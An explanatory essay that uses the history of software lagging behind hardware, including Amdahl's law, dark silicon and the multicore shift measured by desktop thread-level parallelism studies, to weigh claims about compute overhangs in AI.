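# Software lagging behind hardware as historical evidence about compute overhangs in AI

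## What a compute overhang is and how past software lag bears on it

A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is a state in which existing hardware could support much more capable or more numerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems as soon as better software arrives. Forecasters care about overhangs because software can spread much faster than hardware. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a better program can be installed on existing machines in an afternoon. If a large overhang exists when important new software appears, a new kind of AI system could go from almost no copies to a great many with little warning.

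Nobody can observe that event ahead of time, so part of the evidence has to come from the history of computing. There are many past cases of software lag, the delay between a hardware capability becoming available and ordinary programs using it. The best known began around 2004, when chipmakers shifted from making processors faster to putting several on each chip, which most existing programs could not use.

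A core is one independent processing unit on a chip, and a multicore chip has two or more. AI researchers usually count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations developers use to make a model, and inference compute is the number they use to run it afterwards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often use it to judge whether two models made in different ways perform equally well.

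### Three gaps under one word

People who speak of an overhang may have any of three gaps in mind, and it takes different work to close each one.

Unused throughput is the gap between the operations a chip could perform and those it performs on useful work. For example, a program that runs as one long sequence of steps uses only one core of a four-core chip, or a quarter of the chip's capacity. Splitting the work evenly across all four cores makes the program four times as fast, which is the most it can gain from using the idle cores. Similarly, if a program puts 40% of a chip's peak speed into useful work, better use of the chip can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Closing this gap is mostly engineering, since the program performs the same operations and only distributes them better. Sometimes, though, the old method can't be divided, and the programmer also needs a new algorithm.

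A program is algorithmically inefficient if it needs more operations than a better program that gives the same result. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million by reading from the top takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. Checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating takes at most 20. Measuring chip activity wouldn't reveal this inefficiency, because the chip may be fully busy running either program. The size of the inefficiency becomes known only when somebody writes the better program, and for some tasks, such as adding two numbers, there is hardly any improvement left to find.

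Redirectable stock consists of machines doing other work, or factories making other chips, that their owners could switch to AI. For example, a film studio might own 1,000 graphics chips and use 900 to render scenes and 100 to run an AI model. If it switched the 900 to AI, it would have ten times the AI compute the same day. A good enough algorithm can make the switch worthwhile, but the chips change use only when someone decides to spend the money or give up the film.

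These gains multiply. A firm that doubles the share of its chips' speed that it uses, adopts a method needing a fifth of the operations and runs ten times as many chips gets a hundredfold gain, though no single step contributes more than tenfold. This is one way that claims about overhangs reach very large numbers. It is also a reason to be careful with historical cases. The shift to multicore chips mainly left throughput unused, so it provides little direct evidence of how much algorithmic inefficiency remains in AI.

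### Where the idea came from

The idea of a compute overhang grew out of an older argument about when human-level AI would arrive. According to Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), several prominent writers on AI had reasoned that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, arguing that having cheap hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if the critics are right.

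In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a conference talk, Sandberg (2010) argued that how abruptly human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software is the obstacle. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will probably run on the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies, and growth afterwards will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving after it is sufficient while researchers remain stuck. When they succeed, they have a "hardware overhang" that lets them immediately run many copies, or fast or large ones. An early arrival would therefore be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival both late and smooth.

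The two researchers thought software was more likely to be the obstacle. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that the missing ideas came in sequence, so that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not match 1,000 working for ten. That view was reasonable in 2010 but looks weaker now. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the language model GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and hold a conversation, while GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text. In that case extra hardware improved ability, which fits the view that hardware was the obstacle better than the view that software was.

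Others soon took up the idea. Salamon (2011) emphasized speed, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time it exists there may be hardware to run it far faster than a human mind. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser included the argument in a 2012 chapter. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explained the idea for general readers in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, calling it "computing overhang". They imagined AI systems being copied across a huge stock of cheap machines until the systems outnumbered people.

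The fullest early treatment is the chapter on speed in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom considered how hard it would be to improve an AI system once it had reached human level, and treated spare hardware as one reason it might be easy. In the short run, doubling spending doubles the number of computers. Later, the price of computing rises as AI systems take up more of the installed stock, and eventually factories increase production to meet the demand. Bostrom guessed that buying more machines might add several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computing power, and custom chips one or two more. Most of this is redirectable stock, as defined above. Bostrom also described a "content overhang" of existing material, such as the internet, that a system could absorb once it could read properly. He thought an "algorithm overhang" of improvements designed in advance was less likely.

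Bostrom's estimates of how much a project could expand its hardware depend heavily on how much it already uses. He estimated that a million dollars could increase the computing power available to a program running on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, but could not do the same for one that already fills a supercomputer. He accepted that the first human-level system might already fill a supercomputer, and partly for that reason he did not rule out a slow transition.

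In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant doubted that such easy gains would still be available. If hardware is cheap, helpful and able to replace good software to some extent, the participant asked, why would a project have reached human level without already using a lot of it? This is a strong objection. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, describes hardware and software as substitutes, with many different mixtures of the two giving the same performance at Go. Where that holds, researchers who are short of ideas will use the spare hardware to run cruder methods, which reduces the overhang. The reply in the discussion was that some abilities may appear only when the right algorithm does, so that extra hardware achieves nothing beforehand. That could be true, but then the sudden jump comes from the algorithm, and anyone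 who predicts one should explain why the algorithm would work so abruptly.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference entry by the AI futures group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. If owners repurpose that hardware, many other powerful systems soon follow the first. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, powerful systems are expensive at first and stay rare for a while.

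### Many copies, or a fast catch-up

A second use of the term arose later, in debates about pausing AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, imagines a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities during which hardware keeps improving. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities might rise very fast until they return to the old trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* likewise relates overhang to how quickly leading laboratories could improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, and suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

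Both uses of the term describe hardware accumulating while something prevents its use, but they have little else in common. The first, in which many copies of a system can run on the day it arrives, concerns inference compute. In its original form, the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to write the program. The second, in which developers catch up after a pause, concerns training compute, and the obstacle is a rule that a government can lift in a day. Past software lag, such as the slow rewriting of programs for multicore chips, shows how long people took to learn something. It therefore bears mainly on the first use, since developers coming out of a pause might have rather little to learn.

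### How many copies

The copies claim is open to arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of parameters in a language model, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and let *D* be the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Handling one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* FLOP. Training also requires a pass backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about another 4*N*. So:

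- training the model costs about 6*ND* FLOP;
- running it costs about 2*N* FLOP per token;
- the compute that trained the model could instead produce 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

Suppose that the training text has 10^13 tokens and the training run lasts 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same cluster of chips can produce 3 × 10^13 tokens, or about 3.5 million a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 70,000 copies at once.

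The number of copies a cluster can run depends on how much text it processes per day of training. The model's size doesn't affect that number, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. A developer who trained on twice the text in the same 100 days would need a cluster twice as large, and could then run 140,000 copies.

This calculation assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic at the same rate when running the model as when training it. The rate is often lower when running it, because the model generates tokens one after another and the chips lose time fetching parameters from memory. At a third of the training rate, the number of copies would fall to about 23,000. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Ten words is about 13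 tokens, and at that slower pace the example above gives roughly 260,000 copies, which is consistent with Forethought's estimate.

How much work each copy could do is far less certain than how many copies there would be. Forethought acknowledges that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. At a thousand to one, 70,000 copies would at first do the work of 70 people, and efficiency gains would then raise that number.

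The calculation also complicates the distinction that Shulman and Sandberg drew in 2010. On their account, a project at the limit of its hardware would have little left over to run more copies of its system. That is right if running the system takes most of the computing power. But if training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, a project can use all its hardware for training and still run tens of thousands of copies as soon as training ends, provided it delays the next training run. This requires no idle chips, better algorithms or software lag, so the history of software lag can neither establish nor refute this part of the case. That history bears on any further gains that better software could get from the same hardware.

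### What the history can add

One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion did appeal to that history, writing that software takes years to make full use of new hardware features such as multicore chips and graphics processors. The participant quoted Mark Cerny, lead architect of the PlayStation 4 games console, as saying that developers had spent eight years learning in depth how to use the PlayStation 3's unusual processor. The participant expected a new AI algorithm to leave a large overhang for much the same reason.

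The example is good evidence that hardware can hold unused capacity for a long time. But a worrying overhang needs a large gap that closes fast, and here the gap closed through eight years of gradual learning. The implications for AI depend heavily on why the software was late. If the cause was a shortage of skilled programmers, then AI systems that write programs could shorten the delay, and past lags would be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought expects something like this in AI research itself, where automated researchers might cut the doubling time for software efficiency from about six months to a month or two, which it describes as a ballpark figure. If the cause was that the task's steps had to happen in order, more labour, human or AI, would not have helped much.

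So the fact that software once lagged behind hardware settles very little by itself. For each episode, experiment and estimate, we need to ask how large the gap was and how long it took to close.

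## Theory: how much parallel hardware a program can use

Simple arithmetic limits how much faster a program can run when programmers adapt it to a chip with many cores. This limit matters for overhangs because some idle hardware would stay idle no matter how good the software became.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes ten hours on one core. It spends one hour loading data and setting up, which has to happen in order, and nine hours on calculations that any number of cores can share. On 16 cores, the setup still takes an hour and the calculations take 9/16 of an hour, so the program finishes in about 1.56 hours. The speedup, the old running time divided by the new one, is 6.4.

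In general, let *p* be the share of the one-core running time that cores can divide among themselves, and let *n* be the number of cores. If the one-core time counts as 1, the serial part takes 1 − *p* and the parallel part takes *p*/*n*, so:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

As *n* grows, *p*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If 90% of the work is parallel, the speedup stays below 10 however many cores are used. Going from 16 cores to 64 raises it only from 6.4 to 8.8.

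The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equation and argues from empirical evidence. For about ten years, "housekeeping" such as moving data around had made up 40% of the instructions that computers executed in real use, and it seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, which would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. Physical problems also tend to be irregular, with uneven boundaries and calculations that depend on conditions at each point. Amdahl estimated that this would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly three to ten.

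Real programs often fall short of the formula, because cores also spend time coordinating. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a more general law that allows for this:

speedup = *n* ÷ (1 + *a*(*n* − 1) + *bn*(*n* − 1))

Here *a* is the serial share and *b* is the overhead of keeping each pair of cores consistent. If *b* is zero, this is Amdahl's law. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is only 0.001, the speedup peaks at about 6.3 with 30 cores and falls to 4.8 with 100, so the program would run faster on a 100-core machine if it used only 30 of the cores.

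### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that outside academic research, people hardly ever run the same problem on a bigger machine. They use a finer grid or more time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. Loading and starting the program takes about as long as before, so nearly all the added work is parallel. Gustafson had reason to doubt pessimism about parallel speedups because a team at Sandia National Laboratories had just measured speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

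The rows below show how much the growth of the problem matters for the ten-hour program. The serial part stays at one hour, and only the parallel work changes.

| Parallel work | Time on one core | Time on 16 cores | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours, as before | 10 hours | 1.56 hours | 6.4 |
| 36 hours, four times as much | 37 hours | 3.25 hours | 11.4 |
| 144 hours, 16 times as much | 145 hours | 10 hours | 14.5 |

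The bottom row follows Gustafson's formula, speedup = (1 − *p*) + *pn*, where *p* is now the parallel share of the running time on the parallel machine. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) points out that the two laws are mathematically the same. They seem to conflict only because they measure the parallel share differently. The serial hour is 10% of the ten hours on 16 cores, but only 0.7% of the 145 hours that one core would need. Using 0.7% as the serial share in Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 14.5.

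Both men were right, because Amdahl's version gives how much sooner a fixed task will finish, such as recalculating a spreadsheet, while Gustafson's gives how much more calculation will fit into a fixed time, such as a weather forecaster's overnight run. Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's Law for Predicting the Future of Multicores Considered Harmful*, thought most uses fall between the two, since video resolution, for example, will not rise forever. They suggested letting the parallel work grow more slowly than the number of cores, for example with its square root, which gives the middle row.

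Gustafson's version can overstate the benefit of a larger machine, though, because more calculation doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally better result. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA technical report, distinguishes the amount of work from the size of the problem. Doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional weather simulation in every direction, and halving its time step to match, takes 16 times the calculation, so a forecaster with 16 times the computing power gets only twice the resolution.

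### Dividing a chip between large and small cores

Chip designers can reduce the serial part's running time without help from programmers by giving it a faster core. Hill and Marty (2008) extended Amdahl's law to study this. They treated a chip as a fixed area that a designer can divide into many small cores or fewer large ones. They assumed that a core's speed rises with the square root of its area, so a core four times as large is only twice as fast.

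If the same program, 90% parallel, runs on a chip with room for 16 small cores, using 16 small cores gives a speedup of 6.4 over one small core, and using eight cores twice as large gives 6.7. One core four times the size of a small one, alongside 12 small cores, gives 8.75, because the large core halves the time the serial part takes. If only half the program is parallel and all the cores must be the same size, the best chip has a single large core.

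These results assume a fixed problem size. When Juurlink and Meenderinck let the parallel work grow in proportion to the chip, a chip with 16 small cores outperformed every other chip with identical cores on any program that was at least half parallel. They still agreed that designers should make individual cores faster, because they expected a lot of old single-core code to remain in use for decades.

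### Memory traffic

A core can do nothing with data that has not arrived. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, put this limit into a simple graph. It relates a program's speed to its operational intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte that travels between the chip and main memory:

highest possible speed = the smaller of the chip's peak speed and (memory speed × operational intensity)

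Suppose a chip can perform 100 billion FLOP a second and move 20 billion bytes a second to and from memory. A program that adds two long lists of numbers reads two eight-byte numbers and writes one for every addition, so it moves 24 bytes per FLOP. It can manage about 0.8 billion additions a second, less than 1% of the chip's peak, and more cores would not help. To reach the peak, a program must perform at least five FLOP per byte moved, which is the point on the graph where the sloping memory limit meets the flat limit of peak speed.

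Programmers can sometimes raise the intensity by doing more with each number before sending it back to memory. This matters more as arithmetic gets faster. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article on chips built for one kind of task, describes a genetics chip up to 15,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor at one kind of DNA assembly. The article also explains that most programs need to be changed to gain much from such chips. Once the arithmetic takes almost no time, memory limits how fast a program runs, and programmers have to redesign it to use less memory.

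### Dark silicon

Everything so far assumes that a chip can power all its cores at once. For decades this was easy, because shrinking a transistor's length and width by 30% halved its area and power use and made it switch about 40% faster. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore needed no more electricity. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, depended on lowering the voltage with each generation, and eventually the voltage stopped falling fast enough. The result was dark silicon, the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because the chip cannot power and cool all of it together. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, notes that the number of transistors on a chip had grown tenfold over a decade while the voltage fell by only 30%.

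In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much faster multicore chips could get. They started from a 2008 four-core Intel chip and projected five generations ahead. Their projections combined transistor forecasts with data on 152 real processors and 12 parallel programs from a standard test suite. They held the area for cores at 111 square millimetres and the power at 125 watts, and searched for the chip design that would run each program fastest.

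Doubling performance every generation would have given a 32-fold speedup. Using the industry's transistor forecasts, the team projected an average speedup of 7.9 by 2024, with more than half the chip dark by then. Using more cautious forecasts, they projected an average of 3.7. The team called the gap between 7.9 and 32 "nearly 24-fold", but 24 is the difference between the two numbers, and the ratio is about four. Even the 7.9 estimate was optimistic, because the model ignored the time that cores spend coordinating, and the industry forecasts implied that an existing laptop design could run at nearly 12 gigahertz, about four times its actual speed.

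In a later version, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013) concluded that the main cause of the limited speedups was the programs' limited parallelism, not power. When they raised the power limit to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still sped up no more than tenfold. The best chip under the optimistic forecasts had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90% of its speedup. But their model derived the share of each program that could run in parallel from measured speedups and kept it fixed, so the projection does not cover users who would run larger problems on larger chips.

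Chipmakers then let their chips use more power. According to TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here*, 300 watts once seemed the most a high-end chip could use, but Nvidia's AI chips went from 300 watts for the V100 to 700 for the H100. Phones use more power than they used to as well, Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm says in Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon*. Chip designers also used transistors for circuits specialised for particular tasks, which *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) credits with keeping performance rising despite dark silicon. In a set of slides, the computer architect John Hennessy dates the multicore era to 2005–2017 and gives both Amdahl's law and the end of Dennard scaling as reasons why adding cores stopped being worthwhile.

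The 7.9 figure is hard to judge as a forecast because it was for a chip with a power budget that the industry abandoned. The paper's warning about programs has held up better, since more power and more cores do little for a program that cannot divide its work.

### Which idle capacity counts as an overhang

An overhang includes only capacity that a better program could use. It excludes dark silicon, because no software can switch on transistors that the chip cannot cool. Leaving a usable core idle may also waste less capacity than it seems. *Idle Cycles Are Not Wasted Cycles* (2026) describes modern processors as behaving increasingly like one shared budget of compute. Cores on a chip share a power allowance, so when one is idle, the others can often run faster, and turning it on may add little.

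Idle cores are harder to classify when the program is the obstacle. At a speedup of 6.4 on 16 cores, the program above leaves 60% of the chip's capacity unused. If a programmer could split most of the hour of setup among the cores, so that 99% of the work was parallel, the speedup would rise to 13.9 and the same chip would finish the job more than twice as fast. But if every step of that hour needs the result of the one before, a rewrite may achieve nothing. Measuring how busy the cores are while the original program runs would give the same result in both cases.

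We can't tell from Amdahl's law which case it is, because *p* describes a particular program, and another program for the same task may have a different *p*. But this program already uses 40% of the chip, so spreading the same operations across the chip better can speed it up by at most 2.5 times.

Larger gains have to come from performing fewer operations, and these are easily mistaken for gains from parallel hardware. Shi gives the example of a crude sorting method whose work grows with the square of the length of the list. Sorting 10,000 items takes around 100 million steps. If the list is split among ten processors, each sorts 1,000 items in around a million steps, so the sorting finishes 100 times sooner with only ten times the hardware, leaving aside the merging at the end. But one processor sorting the ten short lists in turn would already finish ten times sooner than before. That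 tenfold gain comes from removing an inefficiency in the old program's algorithm and requires no extra hardware.

### Why neural network training is different

A desktop program spends much of its time waiting for user input or computing its next step based on what just happened. Training a neural network is far more regular, and most of the irregularities that worried Amdahl are absent. The software takes a batch of examples, runs the model on each, calculates how each parameter should change to improve the result, averages those changes over the batch, and updates the parameters. The calculation is the same for every example and no example depends on another's result, so thousands of chips can share the work.

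Training also does well under the roofline model, because a chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for every token it is processing. If a parameter takes two bytes and each token needs two operations with it, 500 tokens give roughly 500 operations per byte, compared with one for a single token. In another set of slides, Hennessy lists further reasons specialised chips do well, including simpler control circuits and less precise arithmetic, and presents deep learning as a leading case.

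Still, some of the work has to happen in order. Each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before, and each update has to finish before the next batch can begin. The chips must also combine their results after every batch, and in the simplest arrangement the amount of data each one exchanges depends on the number of parameters and hardly falls as more chips join. Suppose 1,000 chips spend 10 seconds calculating and half a second communicating for each update. With 10,000 chips and the same batch, calculation takes 1 second but communication still takes half a second, so each update is 7 times faster instead of 10. Adding more chips could never make an update more than 21 times faster than it was with 1,000. Developers can hide some of this delay by sending early results while the chips are still calculating.

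They can also do what Gustafson's scientists did and enlarge the batch to keep every chip busy. This shortens training only if the better updates reduce the number needed. Averaging over more examples makes each update less noisy, but the noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. Eventually more examples hardly change the average, so the extra chips contribute little even though they are fully busy. If a run still needs 100,000 updates and each takes at least a second, it will take about 28 hours or more, however many chips it uses.

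Training a larger model avoids much of this because each update gives the chips more arithmetic to do. Developers can therefore use a great deal of spare hardware if they want a bigger model, rather than just the same model sooner.

The same reasoning applies to running a finished model on spare hardware. In Salamon's version of the overhang argument, an AI system runs far faster than a human mind. Today's language models mostly write one token after another, and extra chips can shorten each step only so far. Separate copies working on separate tasks don't have to wait for each other, so spare hardware can more easily run many AI systems than a single very fast one. Amdahl's law applies again if all the copies work on one project. If 1% of the project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, such as waiting for an experiment to finish before designing the next, 70,000 copies would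 complete it at most 100 times as fast as one.

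## The shift to multicore chips and how many cores programs used

Before about 2004, most programmers could ignore Amdahl's law. New processors ran old programs faster, so users of a slow program could wait a few years and buy a new computer. Then clock speeds stopped rising and chipmakers added cores instead, which did little for a program written as one long sequence of steps. Researchers measured how many cores programs used, and one economist tried to estimate what the mismatch between chips and software cost firms.

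### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. In the slides cited earlier, Hennessy shows clock speeds rising more than a thousandfold, from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. Heat ended the rise. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

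Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor stores per volt. While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation of chips cut both capacitance and voltage by about 30%. Even with a 40% faster clock, a transistor therefore used only 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 times as much power as one in the previous generation, or about half. Once voltage stopped falling, each transistor used 0.7 × 1.4 times as much power, or about the same, so a chip with twice as many transistors gave off twice the heat.

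Extra cores were a more power-efficient way to use the transistors than a faster single core. Adding a second core at the same speed doubles the power. Doubling the speed of one core would also double the power at the same voltage, but a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. If the voltage also had to double, the power would rise eightfold.

The switch to multicore chips took Intel by surprise, according to Thompson's *Moore's Law goes Multicore*. Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at 1.4 GHz, and in spring 2002 it announced that the technology could probably reach 10 GHz. Engineering problems then forced it to delay and finally cancel a 4 GHz chip. On 14 October 2004 Intel announced that it would release no faster version of the Pentium 4 and would put its resources into chips with two cores. The first of these went on sale in May 2005. Intel had 86% of the processor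 market, so most computer buyers had little choice. In an interview for the study, Intel told Thompson that neither it nor Microsoft had wanted the switch, but that physics had forced it.

Some chip researchers had expected this. According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, an online history, Kunle Olukotun of Stanford argued in 1996 that designers should use their transistors for several smaller cores, and the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar warned in 1999 that chips would soon draw more power than anyone could manage. But programmers had little reason to prepare while Intel was still promising 10 GHz chips.

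### The warnings to programmers

Herb Sutter, who chaired the committee responsible for the C++ programming language, published *The Free Lunch Is Over* in March 2005. The free lunch was the extra speed that old programs had gained from every new processor without anyone rewriting them. Sutter argued that the major manufacturers had exhausted most of their traditional ways of providing it, so programmers who wanted more speed would have to turn to concurrency, which means dividing a program into tasks that can run at the same time. He considered this the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, a way of organising code that spread widely in the 1990s. According to ACM Queue's *Software and the Concurrency Revolution* (2005), mainstream developers had been able to ignore concurrency for 30 years and would now need new tools for it.

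Thompson cites figures from Hennessy and David Patterson showing that processor performance on a standard set of test programs grew by 52% a year from the mid-1980s, but by only about 20% a year after 2002. A group at Berkeley that included Patterson met for nearly two years to discuss the change and published its conclusions in *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (Asanović and colleagues, 2006). The group estimated that a single processor in 2006 was a third as fast as it would have been under the old trend, and that the next doubling might take five years instead of 18 months. The industry planned to double the number of cores with each generation of chips while letting programmers work much as before. Asanović and colleagues thought this might work for chips with two to eight cores, but doubted it would work much beyond that.

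Patterson was blunter in a 2007 HPCwire interview, *Confronting Parallelism*. He compared the first multicore chips to a desperate long pass in American football and said, "The ball is in the air, but nobody is running yet." *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a National Research Council report to the US government and industry edited by Samuel Fuller and Lynette Millett, still described the move from sequential to parallel computing as something that had to happen. The council did not expect the growth of single-processor speed to recover in the foreseeable future.

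By then everyone in the industry must have known about the problem, so if programs still left most cores idle, it was not out of ignorance.

### How many cores desktop programs used

To use two cores, a program needs at least two threads, which are sequences of instructions that different cores can run at the same time. Counting a program's threads doesn't show how many cores it uses, however, because most threads may be waiting. Measuring how busy the whole machine is doesn't help much either, because a desktop computer spends most of its time waiting for its user. Researchers therefore use thread-level parallelism (TLP), the average number of threads running at once during the time when at least one is running. If *c*₀ is the share of time when nothing is running, *c*₁ the share when exactly one thread is running, and so on up to *cₙ* for a machine that can run *n* threads, then:

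TLP = (*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ + 3*c*₃ + … + *ncₙ*) ÷ (1 − *c*₀)

For example, in one test of Microsoft Word on a Mac, the machine was idle 70% of the time, ran one thread 27% of the time and two threads 3% of the time. The TLP was (0.27 + 2 × 0.03) ÷ 0.30, or 1.1.

A program's TLP equals its speedup if a single core would have to do the same total work and there is no idle time. Under those conditions, the ten-hour program in the previous section, which ran 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores, would have a TLP of 6.4. We can therefore use Amdahl's law to roughly estimate from a program's TLP how much of it is parallel. On a machine with 16 cores, a program with a TLP of 2 is slightly more than half parallel, and one with a TLP of 1.2 is less than a fifth parallel.

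The first of the three studies, *Thread-level parallelism and interactive performance of desktop applications* (Flautner et al., 2000), came before multicore chips reached the desktop. It tested workstations with two to four separate processors, running Windows NT, Linux and BeOS. Developers had already written many programs with several threads, but these programs still behaved mostly as if they had one. A second processor helped mainly by keeping windows and menus responsive while the first did the work. Only a few specialised programs, such as Photoshop and video encoders, used more than two processors.

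Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, repeated the exercise ten years later, when almost every new computer had a multicore chip. Their main machine was a Mac Pro with eight cores that could together run 16 threads at once, tested under Windows 7 and Mac OS X. A person worked through each program at least five times, following a strict script, because automated tools could not handle games and changing web pages. The results varied little between runs. They then repeated the Windows tests on a much weaker machine with an Intel Atom, a low-power chip with two cores that could run four threads.

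| Kind of program | Examples | Average TLP, Mac Pro (at most 16) | Average TLP, Atom (at most 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Adobe Reader | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Music and video playback | iTunes, QuickTime | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Games | Call of Duty 4, Crysis, BioShock | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Web browsing | Firefox, Safari | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Image editing and 3D modelling | Photoshop, Maya | 2.1 | 1.9 |
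| Video editing and encoding | HandBrake, PowerDirector | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Video encoding was the main exception. HandBrake, a free program that converts video from one format to another, processed 12.5 frames a second on two cores, 26 on four and 53 on eight. Its TLP reached 9 on the Mac Pro, where a known bottleneck in the encoder kept it from going much higher. Most other programs ran about two threads at a time or fewer. Firefox kept 38 threads alive on average, but in the main tests it ran only about two at once. Blake and colleagues concluded that programmers used threads mostly to organize their code, for instance by separating the part that draws the window from the part that does the calculation. They note that another group had found the same habit in interactive programs in 1993.

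Even these low figures overstate how many cores the programs themselves used, because the researchers measured the whole system. Most of the improvement in office programs since 2000 came from virus scanners running on another core. On the Mac, browsers scored higher when the user went from site to site in the same tab than when the user opened each site in a new tab, because another thread was clearing the old page from memory.

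The averages make extra cores look less useful than they were, though, because they hide short bursts of parallel work. Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were more than enough for most programs. Suppose an image editor spends ten seconds on work that only one core can do, then applies a filter that would take one core eight seconds but can be split evenly among any number of cores. On two cores the filter takes four seconds, and the TLP for the whole session is 18 ÷ 14, or 1.3. On eight cores the filter takes one second, and the TLP is 18 ÷ 11, or 1.6. Someone looking only at the averages would conclude that two cores are plenty, but the user with eight cores waits three seconds less for the filter. Photoshop on Windows behaved similarly, running a single thread for most of its working time, with short bursts on eight or sixteen threads when the tester applied a filter.

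The Atom tests are the study's best evidence that the software itself was the obstacle to using more cores. On the Mac Pro, Word's TLP may have been low because one core was already fast enough, so nobody had any reason to make it use eight. Blake and colleagues ran the Atom tests partly to find out whether TLP was low only because the fast chip finished each task before the next one began. An Atom core had about 30% of the speed of a Mac Pro core, and the tester complained of long waits in almost every test. While Word was in use, the Mac Pro was idle 74% of the time and the Atom 35%, but Word's TLP rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. Even when users had to wait, the programs mostly could not use a second core.

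Video programs had increased their use of multiple cores the most since 2000, and code that was a research project then had reached ordinary video players. Office programs and web browsers had increased their use a little. Photoshop and QuickTime used multiple cores less than before, which the researchers attributed to faster individual cores.

*Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications* (Feng, Pal and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 18 years. Ronald Dreslinski worked on both this paper and the 2010 study. By 2019 multicore processors were everywhere, and many chip architects had moved on to specialised circuits rather than count on programmers to find work for ever more identical cores.

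### Why the lag lasted

Much of the delay came from the amount of old code. Programmers had written for a single processor for decades, and the National Research Council describes how investment in such software had grown with each new generation of machines. Rewriting it was expensive, and a poor investment while clock speeds were still rising. An Intel interviewee told Thompson that to bother, a firm would have had to want the performance too badly to wait a few years and get it automatically. According to a Berkeley Lab article, even supercomputer users had taken nearly a decade to complete an earlier overhaul of scientific software, and makers of desktop software had even less experience with parallel machines.

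Parallel programs also fail in ways that sequential ones do not. Suppose two threads each add one sale to a running total of 100. Both read 100, add one and write 101, so one sale is lost. This happens only if the second thread reads the total in the brief interval before the first writes its result, so the program may pass thousands of tests and then fail when a customer uses it. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one thread wait until the other has finished, but too many locks make the program run sequentially again. *Multithreading in Desktop Applications*, a study of how threads behave in practice, proposes changing the operating system's scheduler, which decides when each thread runs, to make such errors less likely, because programmers find them hard to catch, test for and fix.

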